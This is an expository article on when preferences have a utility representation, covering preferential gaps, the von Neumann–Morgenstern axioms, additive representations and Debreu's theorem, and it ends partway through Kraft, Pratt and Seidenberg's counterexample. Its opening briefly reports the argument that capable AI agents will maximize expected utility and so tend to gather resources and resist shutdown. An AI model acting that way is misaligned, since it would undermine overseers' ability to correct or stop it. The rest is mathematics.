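# Utility Representation for Incomplete or Disconnected Preferences, and What It Means for Coherence Arguments about AI Agents

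## What does it mean for a utility function to represent preferences?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each option open to an agent, such as a person, company or computer program, with higher numbers for options the agent ranks higher. For example, a program might book holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff or Dublin. It books Cardiff whenever it can, treats Bangkok and Dublin as equally good, and books Amsterdam only when nothing else is available. If we assign 4 to Cardiff, 3 each to Bangkok and Dublin, and 1 to Amsterdam, we can describe the program as booking a destination with the highest number available.

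Some AI safety researchers argue that any capable AI agent will act as though it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, because agents that don't are liable to needlessly give up things they value. If this argument is right, researchers could predict much about systems that nobody has built yet, including a tendency to gather resources and resist shutdown.

Not every agent's preferences have such numbers behind them, though, and the conditions under which they do are fairly demanding.

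### Preference, indifference and gaps

The basic relation is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when it ranks A at least as high as B. For any pair of options, exactly one of four cases holds: both A ≽ B and B ≽ A, only the first, only the second, or neither. *Binary relations and preference modelling* (Bouyssou and Vincke, 2007) sets out these cases.

| | B ≽ A | not B ≽ A |
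|---|---|---|
| **A ≽ B** | indifferent between A and B | strictly prefers A |
| **not A ≽ B** | strictly prefers B | preferential gap |

Bouyssou and Vincke call the last case incomparability; it is also called a preferential gap. Preferences are complete, meaning they have no gaps, when the agent weakly prefers at least one of any two options to the other. They are transitive when A ≽ B and B ≽ C always imply A ≽ C.

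A preferential gap is easy to mistake for indifference in a single choice, but the two differ in how they respond to a small improvement in one option. Suppose a collector may have either a Fabergé egg or a long-lost wedding album, and strictly prefers neither. If the collector is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make them prefer it to the album, since they prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone and are indifferent between the egg alone and the album. Similarly, someone who is indifferent between two identical pots of dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an extra bill. If the collector still has no preference after the dollar is added, they were never indifferent, and the egg and the album form a preferential gap.

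The test can rule out indifference but cannot establish it. Adding a million dollars to the egg might well make the collector prefer it, but this would not show that the collector had been indifferent before, because an indifferent collector would prefer the egg after any improvement, however small. Hare (2010) describes a lack of preference that survives a small improvement as insensitive to mild sweetening. The improvement can be to either option, so the collector may also have no preference between the plain egg and the album with a dollar tucked inside.

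According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at this reasoning in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ruth Chang later named it the Small Improvement Argument. Philosophers mostly use it to argue that values themselves can lack a common ranking, as in Joseph Raz's example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Some critics reply that one career is better, or the two are equal, but we don't know which. John Broome and others reply that it is indeterminate which is better, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Chang holds that the careers are "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare besides better, worse and equal. These objections have less force against gaps in preference, because an agent may fail to rank two options whatever the truth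 about their value. Even an agent that judged two options to be on a par in Chang's sense would weakly prefer neither.

A more practical doubt is that an agent has to choose something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that economists who hold the "revealed preference" view take preferences to be nothing more than dispositions to choose, so completeness holds automatically as long as the agent must pick. But the collector sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album, even after a dollar is added to the egg. If we read such patterns as indifference, the collector is indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the album and the egg plus a dollar, yet strictly prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. These preferences are complete but not transitive, and a utility function can represent them only if they are both.

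Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, and many of them deny that rationality requires completeness. It is far from obvious, for example, that a rational person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the missing comparisons could be filled in without violating any other requirement. Some philosophers also doubt transitivity. Larry Temkin sees no reason why three comparisons of cars should be transitive if speed matters most between A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C. Broome answers that the worth of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with.

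### Building the function

When the set of options is finite, completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility function to exist. One such function sets u(A) to the number of options that A ranks at or above, including A itself. In the holiday case, Amsterdam ranks at or above only itself, so it gets 1. Bangkok and Dublin are tied and both rank above Amsterdam, so each gets 3. Cardiff ranks above all the others, so it gets 4.

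A function u represents the agent's preferences when u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. If there are finitely many options and ≽ is complete and transitive, we can get such a function by letting u(A) be the number of options at or below A. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity everything at or below B is also at or below A, so A's count is at least as high. If A ≽ B fails, then by completeness the agent strictly prefers B, so B's count includes everything in A's count plus B itself and is strictly higher. Conversely, any preferences that a utility function represents must be complete and transitive, because of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large" is transitive.

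Only the order of the counts matters. A function that assigns 1000, 7, 7 and −2 instead of 4, 3, 3 and 1 represents the program's preferences just as well. So does any other strictly increasing transformation of the counts, which is why economists call such a utility ordinal. As Bouyssou and Vincke point out, comparing differences in ordinal utility is generally meaningless, because another equally good function can reverse the comparison.

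### Why infinite sets need a further condition

Assigning utilities by counting the options below each one doesn't work when infinitely many options lie below a given one. If the set of options is countable, meaning they can be listed as first, second, third and so on, Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* instead goes down the list and gives each option a number that ranks it correctly against the earlier ones. This is always possible because there is another number between any two different numbers. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* states that completeness and transitivity are therefore still necessary and sufficient for a utility representation of preferences over a countable set.

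For larger sets, completeness and transitivity are not sufficient. The standard counterexample is the lexicographic order on the plane, which ranks pairs of real numbers the way a dictionary orders words. Suppose the two numbers are an amount of safety and an amount of money. The agent strictly prefers whichever option has more safety, and considers money only when the amounts of safety are exactly equal. This order is complete and transitive, yet no utility function represents it.

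To see why, suppose that u represents these preferences. For every level of safety s, the agent strictly prefers (s, 1) to (s, 0), so u(s, 1) is greater than u(s, 0), and the two numbers bound an interval. For a higher level t, the agent prefers both (t, 0) and (t, 1) to (s, 1), so the interval for t lies wholly above the interval for s. Every interval contains a rational number, and since the intervals do not overlap, different levels of safety get different rational numbers. But there are uncountably many levels of safety and only countably many rational numbers, so no such u exists, even when there are only two possible amounts of money.

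Mandler, an economist, credits the counterexample to Gerard Debreu in 1954. Debreu also found the missing condition, which Hack (2024), in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, gives in its general form: a complete and transitive relation has a utility function if and only if there is a countable set Z of options such that, whenever the agent strictly prefers A to B, some member z of Z satisfies A ≽ z ≽ B. Mathematicians call such a set order-dense. The condition uses the weak relation because requiring z to lie strictly between A and B would rule out the natural numbers, which have a utility function even though no natural number lies strictly between 3 and 4.

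Given Z, a weighted count works again. We list the members of Z and give the nth member the weight 1/2ⁿ. For each option, we add up the weights of all members of Z at or below it, then add the weights of those strictly below it. If the agent strictly prefers A to B, there is a z between them. If z ranks strictly above B, its weight counts toward A's first total but not B's. If z ties with B, its weight counts toward A's second total but not B's. Either way, A's combined total is higher. The lexicographic order has no such Z, because only options with safety exactly s lie between (s, 0) and (s, 1), so Z would need a separate member for every real number s.

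An agent with lexicographic preferences can rank its options coherently, even when no real-valued utility function represents that ranking. Mandler shows that any complete and transitive preference can be expressed as a lexicographic ordering of yes-or-no criteria, applied in sequence.

### A single gap is enough

Incompleteness is a more basic obstacle, and it can arise with only two options. Suppose u represents an agent's preferences and the agent has a preferential gap between A and B. Since u(A) and u(B) are numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so the agent weakly prefers A to B or B to A. This contradicts the assumption that there is a gap.

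If a utility function gives the collector's egg and album different numbers, it wrongly implies that the collector strictly prefers one. If it gives them the same number, it wrongly implies that the extra dollar would create a strict preference. Describing preferences of this kind exactly takes more than one function, as Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024) observe in *Partial Representations of Orderings*.

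### Lotteries and expected utility

Agents rarely know what will come of their choices. Decision theorists model the simplest kind of uncertainty with lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Ordinal utilities for outcomes don't determine how to rank lotteries. Suppose the holiday program has two options: a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam, or a one-in-three chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. If we average the counts, both lotteries score 2. Raising Cardiff's number from 4 to 10 leaves the ranking of destinations unchanged, but the second lottery then scores 4 and the first still scores 2. If we instead raise Bangkok's number from 3 to 3.9, the ranking of destinations is again unchanged, but the first lottery scores higher.

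Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, saw that preferences over lotteries could supply the missing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with three of the same cities. If an agent is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

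The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem turns this into a general result. It concerns an agent with preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes, and it has four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and a mixture giving L with probability p and N otherwise.
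4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. In symbols, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N, for any p above 0 and at most 1.

The agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability.

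The construction follows the Bangkok example. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. By Continuity, the agent is indifferent between any other outcome and some lottery over those two, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By Independence, each outcome in a more complicated lottery can be replaced with its equivalent without changing the lottery's rank, until only the best and worst outcomes remain. The agent then prefers whichever lottery has the larger chance of the best outcome. The coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam reduces to a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, which is more than 1/3, so the program should take the coin flip.

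The theorem holds in both directions, so an agent that violates any one of the axioms can't be an expected-utility maximizer. An agent with a preferential gap violates the first axiom, and the two-line argument above applies unchanged, since expected utilities are numbers too. An agent that puts safety lexicographically ahead of money violates Continuity, because it won't accept even a tiny chance of a less safe outcome for any amount of money. Some people say they would never gamble their lives for ten dollars, though they would accept the small risk of death in crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

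Independence is the axiom people most famously violate. Maurice Allais described the pattern in 1953, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one lottery pays $2,400 whatever happens, and the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing in either lottery, and many of the same people switch to the chance of $2,500. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0) and the second requires the reverse. People still disagree about whether this is a mistake or a reasonable dislike of ending up with nothing when a sure prize was available.

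### What the numbers mean

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function holds more information than an ordinal one because only its zero point and unit are arbitrary. Once this agent's utilities for Amsterdam and Cardiff are set at 1 and 5, Bangkok's must be 4. In general, any two such functions that represent the same preferences over lotteries satisfy u′ = a·u + b, with a positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related in the same way. Ratios of utility differences are therefore meaningful, so for this agent, moving from Amsterdam to Bangkok is worth three times as much as moving from Bangkok to Cardiff. But no option has an absolute utility, and the theorem provides no basis for comparing one agent's utilities with another's. It also doesn't imply that u is a sum of separate terms for, say, a trip's price and its weather. Such a sum, called an additive representation, requires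 further conditions.

None of these results concerns how an agent arrives at its choices. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Decision Theory* says that rational agents only act as if they maximize expected utility and need not have the concept. For example, a utility function represents the preferences of a booking program that stores only "Cardiff, then Bangkok or Dublin, then Amsterdam", although the program does no arithmetic. Conversely, a program might calculate a score for every option but let the scores change with the alternatives on offer, so that it picks A over B, B over C and C over A. No utility function represents those choices, even though the program calculates scores to make them.

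## When can a utility function be written as a sum?

Most options differ in several respects. Someone comparing job offers, for example, might score each offer's bonus, leave and commute separately, add up the scores and take the offer with the highest total. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, calls this the simplest and most common way to combine attributes, with uses from grading exams to planning over time. But many preferences can't be represented by such a sum, including some that have a utility function.

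To define the additive form, we treat an option as a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) with one entry per attribute. The attributes can be features of a job, amounts of different goods, what happens in each time period, or what happens in each possible state of the world. An additive representation consists of functions u₁, …, uₙ, one per attribute, such that

x ≽ y exactly when u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ) ≥ u₁(y₁) + … + uₙ(yₙ).

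Preferences described by a utility function have an additive representation exactly when some strictly increasing transformation of that function is a sum, even if the function itself is not. For example, an agent might rank rectangular plots of land by area, which is length times width. The logarithm of the area ranks the plots in the same order, and it equals the logarithm of the length plus the logarithm of the width.

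### Preferential independence

If two job offers have the same commute, the commute adds the same number to both totals. Switching both offers to another shared commute can't change which total is higher. The same is true for any group of attributes on which two options match. So preferences with an additive representation must satisfy preferential independence, which means that for every group of attributes, the ranking of options that match on those attributes doesn't depend on the values they share.

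A trader who ranks baskets of apples, bread and soap by their resale value at fixed prices satisfies this condition. If two baskets hold the same amount of soap, the trader prefers the one whose apples and bread are worth more in total, whether each basket holds one bar of soap or fifty.

Suppose a freelancer ranks contracts by total pay, which is the bonus plus the number of hours times the hourly rate. One contract offers a $300 bonus and 10 hours of work, and another offers a $100 bonus and 20 hours. If both pay $10 an hour, the totals are $400 and $300, so the freelancer prefers the first. If both pay $30 an hour, the totals are $600 and $700, so the freelancer prefers the second. Changing the shared rate reverses the ranking, which could not happen if utility were a sum of separate terms for bonus, hours and rate. The preferences are still complete and transitive, and total pay is a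 utility function for them, so completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee an additive form.

The freelancer's preferences also show why the condition has to cover groups of attributes. A higher bonus, more hours and a higher rate are each an improvement, whatever the other two attributes are. *Separable Preferences*, a set of MIT lecture notes, calls this weaker property singleton separability. An agent can satisfy it and still trade one attribute for another at a rate that depends on a third, which a sum does not allow.

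### Debreu's theorem

Preferential independence is necessary for an additive representation. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, reprinted in 1983), Debreu proved that for a large class of preferences it is also sufficient. Suppose the options are all the lists we can form by taking x₁ from a set X₁, x₂ from a set X₂, and so on, and that:

1. Each set Xᵢ is connected, meaning that it does not split into two separate non-empty open parts.
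2. The agent's preferences are complete and transitive.
3. The preferences are continuous: for every option y, the options weakly preferred to y form a closed set, and so do the options to which y is weakly preferred.
4. At least three attributes matter. An attribute matters if changing it alone sometimes makes an option better or worse.

Then the preferences have an additive representation with continuous functions u₁, …, uₙ if and only if they satisfy preferential independence for every group of attributes.

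Wakker states the theorem in this form. Debreu also required each Xᵢ to have a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every member of Xᵢ, as the rational numbers do among the real numbers. Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) goes through the proof of Debreu's version but omits some steps.

The theorem doesn't cover attributes that come only in whole units, because a list of whole numbers isn't connected the way an interval of dollars or minutes is. Continuity means that small enough changes to either option leave a strict preference unchanged. The agent that puts safety lexicographically ahead of money violates continuity. When two options are equally safe, it strictly prefers one with a dollar to one with no money, but making the second option even slightly safer reverses that preference.

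The opening assumption, that every combination of attributes is an option, is easy to overlook. If the attributes are what happens to a person in successive years, the agent must have preferences over lives in which the person dies in the first year and earns a salary in the second. John Broome's *The Separability Theorems* (2017) warns that the published proofs depend on an assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts. Later work has relaxed the requirement that every combination be an option. *Conditionally Additive Utility Representations* (Qin and Rommeswinkel, 2017) uses results that cover some sets with missing combinations, provided that the remaining set is connected in several specific ways.

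### Building the sum from indifferences

The proof of the theorem also gives a procedure for measuring the functions using only the agent's indifferences. Suppose an agent ranks job offers by bonus, extra days of leave and commute. We hold the commute fixed for now and assign the value 0 to having no bonus and to having no extra leave.

Next we choose a unit, say two extra days of leave, and give it the value 1. We then look for a bonus that the agent finds exactly as good as those two days. If that bonus is $1,000, it must also have the value 1. To find a bonus worth 2, we offer $1,000 together with the two days and look for a bonus that is as good on its own. We continue by adding the two days to the last bonus we found each time.

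| Bonus with no extra leave | Equally good offer | Value of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | no bonus, 2 days | 1 |
| $4,000 | $1,000, 2 days | 2 |
| $9,000 | $4,000, 2 days | 3 |
| $16,000 | $9,000, 2 days | 4 |

Bonuses spaced like this form a standard sequence. The gaps between them grow from $1,000 to $7,000, but each gap makes up for the same two days of leave, so each is worth the same to the agent.

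To measure leave, we use the $1,000 bonus as the unit. If the agent is indifferent between four days of leave with no bonus and two days with $1,000, then four days have the value 2. Suppose we measure six days the same way and get the value 3. We can now compare offers that we never put to the agent. An offer of $9,000 and four days scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the agent should prefer it to $16,000 and no leave, which scores 4.

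A fixed unit gives only whole-number values, so we halve it to reach values in between. We look for a bonus and an amount of leave that are equally good alone and together are as good as $1,000. Here they are $250 and one day, so each has the value 1/2. Repeating this gives quarters, eighths and so on, and continuity determines the remaining values. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, checked this step and much of the rest of the construction in Lean, a programming language for computer-verified proofs.

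Connectedness and continuity ensure that an exact match exists whenever one bonus is too small and another too large. They also prevent the sequence of bonuses from approaching a limit it never reaches. Suppose the bonuses in the table rose toward $20,000 without ever reaching it. Each bonus is as good as the previous one plus two days of leave, so by continuity $20,000 alone would be as good as $20,000 plus two days. This is impossible because the agent always prefers more leave.

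The procedure involved some arbitrary choices: where to put zero on each attribute, and what to use as the unit. These are the only choices there are. If u₁, …, uₙ and v₁, …, vₙ are both additive representations of preferences that meet the theorem's conditions, then there are a positive number a and numbers b₁, …, bₙ such that

vᵢ = a·uᵢ + bᵢ for every attribute i.

The scale a is common to all the attributes, while each attribute has its own constant. We can therefore compare differences across attributes. For example, going from $1,000 to $9,000 is worth as much to this agent as four days of leave. We can't double only the numbers for bonuses, because this would change the rate at which the agent trades bonuses for leave. But because the constants are separate, it is meaningless to ask whether the bonus or the leave contributes more to an offer's total.

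### Why two attributes are not enough

The numbers in the example also imply indifferences that we didn't use to find them. An offer of $4,000 and two days scores 2 + 1, and an offer of $1,000 and four days scores 1 + 2, so the agent should find them equally good. If it doesn't, adding these scores doesn't represent its preferences.

The commute rules this out. Suppose a commute ten minutes shorter is, on its own, as good as $1,000 or two days of leave. We know that $4,000 alone is as good as $1,000 with two days. By preferential independence, we can exchange the two days for the shorter commute, so $4,000 alone is also as good as $1,000 with the shorter commute. Preferential independence also lets us add two days of leave to both sides, so $4,000 with two days is as good as $1,000 with two days and the shorter commute. The same steps, starting from four days of leave alone, show that $1,000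 with four days is as good as that same offer. So the agent must be indifferent between $4,000 with two days and $1,000 with four.

This argument doesn't work when the only attributes are a bonus and leave. *Separable Preferences* explains that preferential independence between two attributes reduces to singleton separability, which means that how someone ranks amounts of one attribute doesn't depend on the amount of the other. If more of each attribute is always better, this condition holds automatically and doesn't restrict how the two interact.

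Consider a cook who values flour and butter separately but gets extra value from having them in equal amounts, for pastry. The utility of x kilos of flour and y kilos of butter is

U(x, y) = x + y + min(x, y).

These preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and more flour or more butter is always better. Now compare some quantities:

- (2, 1) and (0, 4) both have utility 4, so the cook is indifferent between them.
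- (0, 2) and (0.5, 1) both have utility 2, so the cook is indifferent between them too.

If the preferences had an additive representation with functions u and v, these indifferences would give us two equations:

u(2) + v(1) = u(0) + v(4)

u(0) + v(2) = u(0.5) + v(1)

If we add them and cancel u(0) and v(1), which appear on both sides, we get u(2) + v(2) = u(0.5) + v(4). The cook would have to be indifferent between (2, 2) and (0.5, 4). But U(2, 2) = 6 and U(0.5, 4) = 5, so no additive representation exists.

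The cook's preferences violate the Thomsen condition, which says that if (a, t) is as good as (b, s), and (b, v) is as good as (c, t), then (a, v) must be as good as (c, s). Wakker shows that when exactly two attributes matter and both sets are connected, preferences have a continuous additive representation if and only if they are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy both preferential independence and the Thomsen condition.

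Adding a third attribute reveals the interaction between flour and butter in the cook's preferences. Suppose the cook also receives money, and utility is now x + y + min(x, y) + z, where z is the amount of money in dollars. With no butter, the cook prefers $1.50 to a kilo of flour. If both options include a kilo of butter, the flour adds 2 to utility and the cook prefers it. The ranking of flour and money depends on the amount of butter, so preferential independence now fails, as Debreu's theorem implies.

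The condition gets its name from a problem in geometry. Suppose we draw a graph with bonus on one axis and leave on the other, and add the agent's indifference curves, each joining offers the agent considers equally good. If the preferences are additive, we can relabel the axes with the values u and v, and every indifference curve becomes a straight line on which u + v is constant. The vertical lines, horizontal lines and indifference curves then form three families of parallel lines. Thomsen, and later Wilhelm Blaschke in a more general form, worked out when three families of curves can be straightened in this way, and Debreu applied their result to utility. If the curves can be straightened, a path that follows the three families in turn closes into a hexagon.

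The match between $4,000 with two days and $1,000 with four is an instance of this hexagon condition, a special case of Thomsen's. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) describes the hexagon condition as the weakest known addition that makes the two-attribute theorem work. Li and colleagues present a computer-checked model as evidence that the Thomsen condition doesn't follow from a list of other standard axioms, but their model has an additive representation and therefore satisfies the condition. It lacks a sufficiently fine grid of values instead. The cook example better shows how the Thomsen condition can fail when preferential independence holds.

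### Topology or algebra?

Debreu's conditions on connected sets and continuity are there to ensure that the agent's matching bonuses exist. Another approach assumes more directly that they do. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced it in 1964, and David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky developed it in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). They replace the topological conditions with two algebraic ones:

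- Restricted solvability: if an offer is better than some alternative with a large bonus and worse than it with a small one, then some bonus makes the two equally good.
- The Archimedean axiom: a standard sequence can't take infinitely many steps between two fixed levels. In other words, no difference that matters is infinitely small compared with another.

The Archimedean axiom rules out, for example, the preferences of an agent that puts safety lexicographically ahead of money when both come only in rational amounts. This agent has a utility function, because there are countably many options, and its preferences satisfy preferential independence. But an additive representation would need functions u for safety and v for money such that u(t) − u(s) is greater than v(1) − v(0) whenever t is greater than s, because the agent prefers any gain in safety to a dollar. Since there are infinitely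 many levels of safety between 0 and 1, u(1) − u(0) would have to exceed every multiple of v(1) − v(0), which is impossible because v(1) − v(0) is positive. Fishburn uses this ordering of pairs of rational numbers to make the same point.

The algebraic proof in Fishburn's book defines a kind of addition on offers. To add two offers, we find a bonus that alone is as good as one of them and an amount of leave that alone is as good as the other, then combine the bonus and the leave in a single offer. The axioms ensure that this operation behaves like ordinary addition. For example, the order of adding makes no difference. By a theorem that Otto Hölder proved in 1901, we can then assign numbers to the offers so that better offers get higher numbers and the sum of two offers gets the sum of their numbers.

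Wakker argues that the algebraic approach is better, mainly because it is more general. Krantz and colleagues had shown that their algebraic conditions hold whenever Debreu's do, and theirs also hold in cases that Debreu's exclude, such as an agent that ranks triples of rational numbers by their sum. Debreu's theorem had the advantage of guaranteeing continuous functions, but Wakker proved that if continuous preferences over a product of connected sets have any additive representation, and at least two attributes matter, that representation is continuous. The algebraic approach therefore yields everything in Debreu's theorem. It also doesn't require every attribute to be solvable. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that three are enough if we assume independence, and two if we assume a stronger cancellation condition.

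Wakker also argues that continuity can have testable consequences in combination with other axioms, even though no finite number of observed choices can contradict continuity alone. In Wakker's example, a scientist observes a person's preferences over lists of three numbers. The person is indifferent between (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and also between (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), but strictly prefers (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). No observation violates completeness, transitivity or preferential independence, so the scientist might conclude from Debreu's theorem that the preferences could be additive. But if they were, we could write the two indifferences as equations between sums of utilities, add them and cancel the common terms. The result would be that (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are equally good, which contradicts the person's strict preference.

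Solvability has the same problem, as Wakker admits, but in this setting the Archimedean axiom does not, which seems a modest advantage. For testing whether an agent's preferences are additive, the more useful lesson is to look for failed cancellations like this one, since checking the axioms separately can miss them.

### Expected utility as a sum over states

Expected utility is an additive representation in which the attributes are states of the world. The entry for each state is the outcome the agent gets if that state turns out to be the actual one. In Allais's lotteries with a hundred tickets, we can take the states to be "ticket 1", "tickets 2 to 34" and "tickets 35 to 100". The lottery that pays nothing, $2,500 and $2,400 in those states has an expected utility of

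0.01·u($0) + 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.66·u($2,400).

This is a sum of three functions, one per state, and each is the same utility function u multiplied by the state's probability.

Preferential independence then means that if two lotteries give the same outcome in some state, changing that shared outcome doesn't change which lottery is preferred. Leonard Savage called this the sure-thing principle. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom, the third lottery mixed into both sides is likewise a shared part that doesn't affect the comparison. People who show Allais's pattern violate both, because changing the shared outcome on tickets 35 to 100 changes which lottery they prefer.

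An additive representation over states is more general than expected utility, because it allows a different function for each state. For example, an umbrella may be worth more in the rain than in the sun. If the functions differ, we can't separate the agent's probabilities from its utilities. Suppose every improvement counts for twice as much in the rain as in the sun. The agent might think rain is twice as likely, or it might care twice as much about what happens when it rains.

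Wakker's further condition, cardinal coordinate independence, rules this out. Roughly, if one exchange of outcomes is a bigger improvement than another in one state, it can't be a smaller improvement in a different state. Continuous, complete and transitive preferences that satisfy this condition have an expected-utility representation with a single continuous function u and unique probabilities, as long as at least two states matter. The condition implies both preferential independence and the cancellation condition needed when there are two attributes.

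### Goals over time

The attributes can also be time periods, so that an option is a history of what happens in each period. An agent with an additive representation over time acts as though it scores each period separately and adds up the scores. By preferential independence, its ranking of plans for the future doesn't depend on what has already happened. It has no reason to seek variety or to make up for yesterday's failure, unless the description of the present period includes the relevant facts about the past.

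The scores may follow a different function in each period. To get the discounted sum that economists usually assume, we also need stationarity. Suppose two histories end in the same outcome. Stationarity requires that moving that outcome from the end to the beginning, so that everything else happens one period later, leaves their ranking unchanged. *Separable Preferences* shows how the uniqueness result turns this into a discount factor. The functions for periods 0, 1, 2 and so on represent the same preferences as the functions for periods 1, 2, 3 and so on, so they can differ only by a common scale δ, once we set their zeros to match. The total is then

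u(z₀) + δ·u(z₁) + δ²·u(z₂) + …,

where z₀, z₁ and z₂ are what happens in each period. Nothing so far forces δ to be less than 1, so the agent may care more about later periods than earlier ones.

If there is no last period, the choice of δ can matter a lot. In the notes' example, a tree yields one unit of utility a year for T years if its owner cuts it down in year T. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best time to cut is year 7, and with a factor of 0.99 it is year 69. If the owner doesn't discount and prefers whichever plan eventually has the higher running total, waiting longer is always better, so there is no best time. If the owner cares about average utility over the infinite future, every plan scores zero.

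Many ordinary goals are not additive over time. Suppose an agent has to fill a 100-liter tank without spilling, and we describe each hour by how much water it adds. If it added 20 liters in the first hour, it would rather add 40 in the second hour than 10. If it added 90, it would rather add 10 than 40. No sum of hourly scores gives this ranking. We could restore a sum by including the tank's level in the description of each hour, but then many combinations of hours would be impossible. For example, an hour that ends at 60 liters can't come just before one that begins at 20.

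Qin and Rommeswinkel study a middle case, in which the value of consumption in one period depends on consumption in the period before, as it does for people who form habits or grow tired of things. They give conditions under which utility is a sum of functions of neighboring periods, such as f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃). The main condition is that the past and the future are independent once the present is fixed.

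The agent with the tank can still maximize expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to lotteries over outcomes, and an outcome can be an entire history. The agent can assign utility 1 to a full tank and 0 to any other result, without scoring each hour separately. It then adds up the utilities of the possible histories, weighted by their probabilities, and can satisfy all four axioms even though its goal can't be written as a sum over time.

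## What goes wrong when the set of options has gaps?

The word "disconnected" can describe either the options or the preferences. A set of options is disconnected if it splits into separate parts, as when job offers come with one or two weeks of leave but nothing in between. Preferences are disconnected if the options fall into blocks that the agent never compares with each other. Either can happen without the other. Someone may be able to rank any two job offers even though leave comes only in whole weeks. An agent that can have any combination of safety and money might compare two options only when they are equally safe. Each level of safety is then a separate block, although no options are missing.

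Missing options don't stop an agent with complete and transitive preferences from having a utility function. If there are finitely many options, for example, each option's utility can be the number of options that rank at or below it. But the gaps may leave the agent without an additive representation.

### Where the measurement breaks down

To measure preferences with a standard sequence, we need an exact match at every step, such as a bonus exactly as good as two days of leave. If some bonus amounts are unavailable, there may be no such match.

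Suppose the employer pays bonuses only in multiples of $5,000. The agent prefers two days of leave to no bonus, but prefers $5,000 to the two days. None of the possible bonuses is exactly as good as the leave, so we can't construct even the first step of the sequence. We learn only that two days are worth more than nothing and less than $5,000.

Sometimes the result is just a less precise measurement. But preferences that no sum represents may also satisfy the usual conditions, because there are too few indifferences for those conditions to apply to. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components*, gives an example with two attributes that have four levels each. If we call them bonus and leave, the agent's utilities are:

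| | Leave 0 | Leave 1 | Leave 2 | Leave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bonus 0** | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| **Bonus 1** | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| **Bonus 2** | 15 | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| **Bonus 3** | 24 | 30 | 33 | 36 |

A higher level is always better, so preferential independence holds. The Thomsen condition also holds, but only because no two ties in the table fit its pattern. With the bonus level written first, the ties are between (0, 3) and (1, 1), between (1, 0) and (0, 2), and between (2, 2) and (3, 0). If the preferences had an additive representation with functions u and v, each tie would give an equation. Adding the three equations and cancelling common terms would give u(2) + v(3) = u(3) + v(1), so the agent would be indifferent between (2, 3) and (3, 1). Their utilities are 27 and 30, so the preferences have no additive representation.

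### Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's ordering

More attributes don't help if each takes only a few values. Suppose a museum director ranks every selection from five paintings, a to e. Each painting is an attribute with two values, in or out. An additive representation assigns each painting a number and ranks selections by their totals. Preferential independence means that adding the same painting to two selections that both lack it never changes which one the director prefers.

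Bruno de Finetti studied the same structure in probability theory, with possible states of the world in place of paintings and events in place of selections. He conjectured that any complete and transitive ranking of events by likelihood comes from some assignment of probabilities if it satisfies this independence condition, ranks no event below the impossible event, and ranks the certain event above the impossible one. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959 with a ranking of the subsets of a five-element set. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) describes their counterexample.

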